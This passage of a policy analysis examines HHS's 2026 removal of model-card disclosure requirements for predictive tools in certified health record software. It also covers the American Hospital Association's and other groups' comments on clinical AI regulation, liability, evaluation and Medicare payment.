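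ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposal, gives general reasons for the cuts: the software already has many of these capabilities, other rules duplicate the requirements, or they impede innovation. HHS argued that no publicly available evidence showed that model cards benefited patient care. For example, it had found no sign that they had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, HHS also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

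HHS estimated that the proposal would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026). That is about 4,000 hours per developer, or roughly a year's work for two full-time employees. The estimate covers all the changes to the program, so it doesn't show how much time developers spend on the model cards.

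### What the AHA told HHS

The AHA commented on HTI-5 on February 27, 2026, four days after it sent its letter on AI in clinical care. The American Hospital Association (2026) praised many of the proposed cuts but asked HHS to keep the decision support criterion unchanged. It said that hospitals had described the criterion as "one of the few examples of transparency standards providing information on AI" and that they used this information when buying and deploying tools.

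The AHA also called the "black box" nature of algorithms one of the main barriers to adopting AI. It said the criterion helps by showing hospitals how a developer designed, tested and evaluated a predictive or generative tool, and how to use it. The AHA considered this information critical to trust and patient safety.

The American Hospital Association also asked HHS to keep requiring developers to test their software in live settings and report the results, which it said becomes more important as AI spreads. It wanted HHS to study the effects and issue guidance before adding AI to the information blocking definitions, because the change could affect how hospitals apply HIPAA and state privacy and AI laws.

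These comments are consistent with the American Hospital Association's (AHA) October letter, which covered the transparency rules for certified software in a single sentence in its list of frameworks. When HHS proposed removing the rules, the AHA defended them in detail, even though it generally favors deregulation and hoped lighter rules would lower software prices.

The AHA's position on security is harder to reconcile with its other requests. It urged HHS to keep all 13 privacy and security criteria, warning that removing "baseline cybersecurity requirements" would put the whole health care system at risk. But its earlier February letter had asked HHS to withdraw an update that would set stricter baseline requirements for hospitals. Security built into software protects every hospital that buys it, and the AHA feared developers would otherwise charge extra for it. Attackers can also get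 in, however, through a hospital's own accounts and servers, so the AHA's warning about system-wide risk also supports minimum standards for hospitals.

### The final rule

HHS released the final rule on October 26, 2026. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027. So developers must keep providing model cards until late December.

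*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that HHS scaled back its proposal, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, revising seven and leaving 39 unchanged. The AHA got much of what it had asked for, but not what it wanted on AI disclosure.

| Subject | What the AHA asked for | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards and risk management for predictive tools | Keep | Removed |
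| Privacy and security criteria | Keep all 13 | Basic requirements kept |
| An older format for exchanging records, which many rural hospitals use | Keep | Kept for several more years |
| AI in the information blocking definitions | Study the effects first | Decision postponed |

According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the HTI-5 rule no longer requires developers to display the source attributes, keep them current, or follow the federal requirements for managing a tool's risks, which included watching for model drift. In February, the AHA had asked HHS for standards on developer transparency and post-deployment monitoring. Eight months later, HHS removed the requirements closest to those standards for predictive tools in health record software.

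HHS estimates the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. The savings go to developers, who may or may not lower their prices. Extra costs of about $22,000 a year at each of the AHA's nearly 5,000 members would cancel out the annual savings. A hospital could spend that much on staff time getting the same information from several vendors and checking it, though many will probably not try.

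The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the rule and said that several of the certification changes would help both developers and providers. Its statement does not mention model cards.

### HHS's argument from existing rules

HHS gave three main reasons for its decision on model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule. The department said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

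The last reason closely resembles the AHA's own case for relying on existing frameworks. The AHA had warned that new AI rules could duplicate old ones. HHS used the same reasoning to remove an existing AI rule because, it said, other frameworks on the AHA's list already dealt with the problem. Showing that two rules overlap doesn't establish which one should go, and HHS chose to remove the one that hospitals wanted to keep.

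The overlap is also smaller than HHS suggested, because the FDA doesn't regulate some decision support software. Nonalgorithmic notes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for those tools, and that it doesn't cover whether they are accurate.

Complying with that rule also depends on the kind of information HHS has stopped requiring developers to disclose. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The model card showed whether a tool used some of these characteristics. Hospitals still have the same duty but will have to ask each developer for that information.

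### Whether hospitals used the disclosures

HHS was probably right that few clinicians read model cards during care. A nurse responding to a sepsis alarm has no reason to look up who funded the software. But according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the removal opposed it, and some pointed out that the cards' actual readers were the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's software. A committee might read a card once, before approving a tool for thousands of patients, so how often clinicians open the card is a poor measure of its value.

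There is little evidence that committees read the model cards. The AHA based its statement on what its members told it and named no hospital that had rejected, changed or tested a tool because of a model card. AMIA, an association of health informatics specialists, warned in its *Washington Download* (2026) that removing the AI transparency criteria could create unintended risks, but this warning is not evidence that committees used the cards either.

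HHS's lack of evidence doesn't prove much, though, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the proposal came out. A hospital that bought a tool in mid-2025 might still have been installing it. ASTP/ONC's figures on how many hospitals evaluate their predictive tools were for 2024, before developers had to provide the cards. The office could have tested both HHS's claim and the AHA's at little expense by using a later round of the same survey to ask hospitals whether they had read the cards and what they did as a result.

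Older evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure left large gaps, even at Epic, the biggest supplier. In a 2022 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its predictive models with published guidelines for such documents. The typical document covered about 40% of the applicable items. The study doesn't show that the missing items would have changed a hospital's decision.

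The cost argument is also weaker for existing products than for new ones. Established developers have already built the screens that display the cards, so they save only the cost of keeping the information current. A new company would also save the cost of building the screens, and HHS hopes that lower barriers will bring in more competitors. Hospitals would benefit from that competition, but they would find it harder to compare tools without standard information about them.

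### Getting the information without the federal rule

Hospitals can still ask developers for all the information that was on the cards. Nonalgorithmic recommends that the purchase contract require the 31 items and an update whenever the model changes. A hospital could also save the current cards before December 28 to later compare a tool's performance with what the developer promised.

Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that hospitals will now have to judge these tools without standard disclosures from developers. Hospitals always had to test tools on their own patients, but now they lose their right to those disclosures as a starting point. Yesil also writes that Epic has promised to keep publishing its documentation, but gives no source. Even if Epic keeps publishing it, the company could drop an item or change the format at any time, and smaller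 developers have made no such promise.

Large hospital systems can probably get the information by insisting on it, but small ones, with less bargaining power, may not.

California's SB 503, which requires similar disclosures, takes effect four days after the federal requirement ends and will partly replace it. Developers may send the same document to customers everywhere. If they don't, a hospital in Phoenix will have to negotiate for information about its sepsis alarm that a Los Angeles hospital using the same software has a legal right to receive.

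## What other respondents asked for and how HHS responded

Six other organizations filed detailed answers with HHS on the same day as the AHA. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2026) represents more than 1,000 for-profit hospitals and health systems, and AAMC (2026) represents medical schools and nearly 500 academic health systems and teaching hospitals. AMIA (2026) wrote for more than 6,000 informatics specialists, AdvaMed (2026) for medical device makers, and LeadingAge (2026) for more than 5,400 nonprofit organizations that serve older people, including nursing homes. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), an independent office within the federal Small Business Administration, reported what it had heard from more than 70 participants at a January roundtable.

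| Respondent | Main request | Clearest difference from the AHA |
|---|---|---|
| FAH | One federal framework for AI in health care | Would override state AI laws as well as state privacy laws |
| AAMC | Clearer liability and better payment for teaching hospitals | Suggests that states rewrite their liability standards |
| AMIA | Oversight that becomes stricter as a tool's risk rises | Would pay only for tools of demonstrated value |
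| AdvaMed | Predictable FDA review and stable Medicare payment | Opposes broad new monitoring duties for device makers |
| LeadingAge | Federal standards, and money for nursing homes' technology | Wants a ban on using AI to deny necessary care |
| SBA Office of Advocacy | Standards that small practices can rely on | Would protect health systems from liability if their tools meet national standards |

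These letters are a tiny share of the 7,330 comments, and they mostly describe patients' concerns secondhand. The Asian & Pacific Islander American Health Forum (APIAHF, 2026), a health advocacy group, wrote to HHS about security and guardrails, effects on workers, and transparency.

### New rules or existing ones

FAH agreed with the AHA that HIPAA is a sound basis for governing patient data, but it went further on state law by asking for a single federal framework, including a national privacy law, that would expressly override state laws on AI in health care. That framework could also override state rules that hospitals like, such as California's limits on using AI to deny coverage, unless Congress wrote equivalent federal rules.

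FAH also objected to letting individual patients opt out of AI. Software that warns of drug interactions is part of the system doctors use to order drugs, so a hospital would need a second, manual process for every patient who declined. This is a good argument against opt-outs from built-in safety checks, but a weaker one for an AI scribe, which a doctor can switch off. AMIA said patients' concerns include the use of AI without their awareness or consent.

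AAMC also complained about differing state laws, but it said states had stepped in because there was no federal framework. This complicates the AHA's request that HHS avoid standalone AI rules. If existing federal rules leave gaps, states have more reason to fill them, and hospitals that operate in several states face more of the variation they dislike.

LeadingAge wanted new federal standards on bias, accuracy, human oversight and appeals. Nursing homes are closely regulated, and LeadingAge said that uncertainty about the rules discourages them from adopting even documentation software. It therefore asked HHS to state explicitly that appropriate AI is allowed, by amending licensing rules and Medicare's conditions of participation, which providers must meet to receive Medicare payment. For AI that isn't a medical device, however, LeadingAge preferred guidance to "new layers of regulation".

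HHS had asked for exact citations of the rules to change, and AdvaMed supplied draft text. It proposed adding the development and validation of AI models to HIPAA's definition of "health care operations", which do not require patient authorization. In the Minnesota and Wisconsin example, this would settle the question under HIPAA, but Minnesota's consent law would still apply. HHS could make this change itself, whereas the AHA's requests on preemption and Part 2 require action by Congress.

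AdvaMed also wanted to make it easier to remove patients' identities from data. Under HIPAA's simpler method, an organization must reduce dates about a patient to the year and delete at least the last two digits of zip codes. To keep full dates and zip codes, it needs an expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. AdvaMed asked HHS to let organizations keep both without an expert when an AI project needs them.

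Dates help train models that predict how an illness will progress, but an admission date and a zip code can also help someone identify a patient. HIPAA stops applying once data counts as de-identified. AdvaMed would limit the use of such data to the AI project, but it's unclear how HHS could enforce that limit against a company that HIPAA doesn't cover. AAMC warned that increasingly capable models can re-identify people in data that hospitals thought was anonymous.

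The letters from FAH, AAMC, AMIA, AdvaMed and the SBA Office of Advocacy mention neither the proposed Security Rule update nor Part 2. This suggests that these respondents didn't consider those rules leading obstacles to clinical AI, though it doesn't mean they support the rules, which have had their own comment periods.

### Liability when AI contributes to harm

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove that a clinician owed her a duty of care, failed to meet the standard of a reasonably careful clinician, and injured her as a result. A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as failing to maintain equipment. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn of a danger, but courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

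State law governs most of this, but federal law affects suits against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. The ruling generally doesn't protect makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) process, which most AI-enabled devices use.

Participants at the SBA Office of Advocacy's roundtable asked who is liable when a manufacturer changes an algorithm without the clinician noticing. Suppose a developer updates a hospital's sepsis alarm in March and doesn't tell the staff. In April the alarm stays silent for a patient with early sepsis, her doctor starts antibiotics six hours late, and she loses a leg. Her lawyer could argue that:

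- the doctor should have recognized the infection without the alarm
- the hospital should have tested the new version
- the developer released a defective product.

The third claim may be the hardest to prove because the evidence includes training data and test results that the developer treats as trade secrets.

If a jury awards $2 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the developer, the developer's share is $1 million. But in some states the patient can collect all of it from the hospital, which then has to recover the developer's share. If the purchase contract caps what the developer owes the hospital at $100,000, the hospital and its doctor bear $1.9 million instead of $1 million. LeadingAge warned that vendors' contracts may shift risk disproportionately to providers, especially nonprofits with few lawyers.

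Clinicians also have reason to worry about liability. The SBA Office of Advocacy wrote that the clinician "is liable for any misdiagnosis". That overstates the law, because a careful doctor can make a wrong diagnosis without committing malpractice. But a doctor can be sued for following bad advice from AI or for overriding good advice. AMIA wrote that relying on opaque software may shift liability to clinicians who have little insight into how it works.

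AAMC suggested that states update their standards to divide fault among AI developers, health record companies and providers, "as is done in aviation when automation fails". The comparison is only partly helpful. Aircraft carry flight recorders and federal investigators examine crashes, so courts can often find out what the automation did, but a hospital may be unable to show which version of a model was running or what it displayed. The aviation example therefore supports keeping better records at least as much as it supports changing how courts divide fault.

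The SBA Office of Advocacy asked HHS to explore "safe harbors" that would legally protect health systems whose AI tools meet recognized national standards for validation, documentation and governance. It argued that AI can't reduce doctors' workload if they have to independently validate or override its output. A safe harbor would reward hospitals for choosing well-tested tools, but it would weaken their incentive to catch the errors those tools still make. An injured patient might get no compensation if the hospital were immune and she couldn't prove the tool was defective. HHS also couldn't grant immunity from state malpractice law on its own.

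FAH proposed holding developers accountable for harm caused by flaws in their products and exempting hospitals that only use the tools from developers' obligations. It also said clinicians must remain the final decision-makers. These principles can conflict in court, because a developer can argue that the clinician made the final decision and should have noticed the error. The experiments on automation bias suggest that clinicians often miss such errors.

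The Health IT End Users Alliance asked HHS to determine the right balance of accountability, considering developers' role in creating and maintaining AI. AdvaMed skipped the question on liability. HHS had limited that question to AI that isn't a medical device, so device makers had some reason to skip it.

Healthcare Innovation's roundup of comments from clinical groups lists unclear liability as one of the key barriers. The AHA's February letter also addressed liability, but the AHA seems to have treated it as secondary, since neither its column restating the requests nor Becker's Hospital Review's five-point summary mentions it.

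HHS can influence liability even though it can't rewrite state law. If it published standards for testing AI after an update, a court could compare a hospital's conduct with those standards. LeadingAge and FAH asked for model contract terms, which would help small providers negotiate with vendors. HHS could also require certified health record software to log each tool's version and output. Those logs would help courts in the sepsis case whichever rule on fault they applied.

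### Who should evaluate the tools

The AHA wanted vendors to monitor their products because many hospitals lack the staff to do it. AdvaMed, whose members would have to do much of that work, objected to the "blanket recommendations for enhanced post-market oversight" in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. AdvaMed wanted the FDA to focus on advanced systems such as deep neural networks, arguing that existing rules generally work well for simpler kinds of machine learning.

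Complexity is a poor guide to whether a tool needs monitoring. Epic's sepsis model, which performed poorly at the University of Michigan, used a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. AAMC cited a 2022 study by Vela and colleagues in *Scientific Reports*, which found that 91% of models, including simple models as well as neural networks, lost accuracy over time. The study covered several industries, so the figure doesn't measure how often medical tools fail.

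AMIA would base oversight on how much harm a tool could do:

| Risk | AMIA's proposal |
|---|---|
| Low, such as software that improves workflow | Streamlined oversight |
| Moderate | Validation and ongoing monitoring |
| High | Thorough testing before and after deployment, continuous monitoring and a transparent algorithm |

This resembles the AHA's request for risk-based standards, but the AHA wanted to exempt clinical decision support from its monitoring standards for devices. AMIA's letter contains no such exemption, so a sepsis alarm would presumably fall into one of AMIA's upper tiers.

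FAH and the SBA Office of Advocacy both saw a role for private certification. FAH wanted HHS to recognize voluntary programs and to support independent laboratories and public "test beds" where developers could test tools. The SBA Office of Advocacy argued that small hospitals could then rely on a certificate instead of validating every tool themselves. AdvaMed opposed requiring third-party evaluation, saying it could expose proprietary methods and raise costs. It preferred industry-wide consensus standards.

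Certification would spare hospitals from repeating the same basic tests, which is particularly useful for tools the FDA doesn't review. But laboratory tests can't show how a tool will work with a particular hospital's patients. In the invented example of the two hospitals, the tool would have had the same certificate at both, although far fewer of its alarms were real at one.

The respondents also disagreed about who decides whether a hospital adopts AI. The SBA Office of Advocacy said physicians have the most influence. AMIA named executives, IT departments and governance bodies, and said that nurses and frontline clinicians often have too little say. Both may be right, since the roundtable focused on small practices. AMIA's concern matters more for evaluation, because a committee that rarely hears from nurses may not learn that they are ignoring an alarm.

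### Who should pay

All six respondents discussed payment, and most wanted Medicare to pay more for AI. They disagreed most over how much evidence Medicare should require first. AMIA wanted payment to reward "demonstrated value, not adoption for its own sake", with pilot programs before broad reimbursement. This is stricter than the AHA's request, which is based on what tools cost hospitals.

In fiscal 2024, only 29% of AAMC members reported that they had fully integrated AI tools for clinical support, and 23% reported that they had fully integrated AI diagnostics. Members also had trouble measuring performance against cost. AAMC still asked CMS to extend the inpatient add-on payment for new technology to outpatient care and to consider paying it for longer. It advised against relying heavily on new billing codes because CMS would have to set a value for each one.

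AdvaMed asked for at least five years of stable payment when CMS puts software in a New Technology group. It also wanted to change a separate program that pays hospitals extra for new outpatient devices. Software can't qualify for that program because a device must touch human tissue and be either surgically implanted or inserted, or applied to a wound or other skin lesion.

FAH asked for equal payment for all tools that meet the same standards, including those hospitals build themselves. It also asked CMS not to penalize providers when AI helps them identify high-risk conditions earlier or more accurately. That request is reasonable when the diagnosis is correct, but insurers dispute the accuracy of diagnoses recorded with hospitals' coding software.

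LeadingAge asked for targeted add-on payments and a certification program designed for long-term care. It justified the extra money by pointing to a 2009 law under which the federal government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. Most long-term care providers weren't eligible, so many nursing homes lack the systems that AI tools depend on.

The SBA Office of Advocacy made the proposal most similar to HHS's hope for cheaper care. It suggested paying less for some AI-based readings but allowing them more often. This could help rural patients who wait a long time for a specialist, but it might not save money. If Medicare cut its payment for a reading from $100 to $60 and doctors ordered twice as many, Medicare would spend 20% more.

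The AHA made it a condition that payment for AI not reduce funding for other services. FAH, AAMC, AMIA, AdvaMed and the SBA Office of Advocacy did not repeat this condition in their letters. AAMC came closest by asking for larger annual increases in Medicare rates generally.

### The June 2026 update

HHS held a 44-minute online event on June 25 to describe what it had learned. Bennet (2026), in *HHS Vows to Prioritize Guidance, Coordination for AI Adoption in Clinical Care*, reports that the department had reviewed more than 7,000 comments, which fits the Federal Register's total. The speakers didn't name any respondents or say how many had made each request.

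According to HHS's transcript, Arman Sharma, the deputy chief AI officer, said the comments showed three needs. Respondents wanted HHS to coordinate its agencies and make clear which one to approach. They wanted help putting AI into practice and governing it, because good regulation and payment would not be enough to fit a tool into a clinic's routine. They wanted better ways to evaluate tools and to define what makes one clinically good. Olsen (2026) gives the same list in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

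These needs do appear in the letters. FAH asked for guidance that several agencies would write together, LeadingAge wanted clearer roles for CMS, ONC and the FDA, and AMIA wanted practical guides to governance and monitoring. But the officials' list leaves out much of what the AHA requested:

| The AHA's subject | What officials said on June 25 |
|---|---|
| Aligning AI policy across agencies | Discussed it at length |
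| Monitoring AI devices after deployment | The FDA supported oversight that matches risk and continues after sale, but announced no standard |
| State privacy laws | Nothing, though Sharma praised the president's December action against state AI laws |
| The Security Rule, Part 2 and vendors' HIPAA duties | Nothing |
| Clinician review of insurers' denials | Nothing |
| Medicare payment for AI | Left it out of the event |
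| Liability | Nothing |

When officials discussed money, they talked mainly about spending less. Mark Atalla, a deputy national coordinator at ONC, said Medicare spending would grow from about $1.2 trillion in 2025 to $2.1 trillion in 2032, while enrollment would rise from 69 million to 78 million. On those figures, spending per person would rise by about 55%. Atalla hoped that AI would add to care "in a deflationary way".

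HHS also presented research programs. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical technology, is supporting an AI agent for patients with heart failure. The agent is supposed to diagnose problems and change medications itself instead of sending the patient to a clinician. ARPA-H is also funding a system to help people supervise such agents, and health systems will test the technology in randomized trials. This agent would not fit FAH's rule that clinicians make the final decision, and a court would find it harder to hold a doctor responsible. Nobody at the event discussed that problem.

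The Administration for Community Living, which supports older and disabled people, described a prize competition for AI that helps caregivers. The agency had announced the competition a few months before the event, so it was not a new response.

Atalla said the public would "see more from us in the coming weeks and months" on coordination, adoption support and evaluation, but gave no titles or deadlines. Rick Abramson, who directs digital health at the FDA's device center, was more specific, saying the agency would release ideas on advanced clinical AI for comment "in very short order".

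### What HHS has done since June

The FDA kept that promise in less than eight weeks. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reported on the agency's August discussion paper on generative AI devices. But Abramson had said in June that the FDA drew its themes from its workshops, listening sessions and comments on its own documents. The HHS request may have reinforced those themes, but he didn't credit it with producing the paper.

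*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the FDA set out plans to finalize guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI in the coming year. The device guidance appears to be the draft that AdvaMed criticized. The FDA had written that draft 11 months before HHS asked for comments, so respondents didn't prompt it, though they could still affect its final wording.

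In September, *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) reported that clinical AI had become one of CMS's top strategic priorities, with questions about evidence, safety and human oversight still open. On December 2, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that guaranteed reimbursement could increase adoption of AI-enabled devices and change how providers deliver care. Guaranteed payment for devices is closer to the AHA's payment request than anything officials said in June, but it would not by itself cover scribes or other administrative software, or protect the funding of other services.

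HHS's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which studies how to make care safer and better, announced a two-part "Super Intelligence for Healthcare Improvement Initiative" on October 7, according to AHA (2026). There is no clear sign that the request for comments led to the initiative, though the subject fits. AHRQ didn't speak at the June event, and Abramson didn't include it in his list of agencies working with the FDA on AI.

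In October, ONC ended the requirement for model cards, which hospitals could use to evaluate tools. The decision went against a need that officials had earlier said they heard. HHS had proposed the change before most respondents wrote to it about AI in clinical care, and it took separate comments on the proposal.

Even HHS's general aim of coordination predates its review of the comments, since FAH quoted the department's "One HHS" slogan in February. To show that the comments changed a policy, HHS would have to cite them in a decision or explain what it had planned before reading them. A 2010 law normally requires agencies publishing a final rule to answer the SBA Office of Advocacy's comments, but a request for information doesn't produce a final rule. AdvaMed complained that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine while doing little to clarify payment.

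The actions since June have come from individual agencies. None gives hospitals a department-wide guide to HHS's AI responsibilities, which would meet the first need Sharma described.
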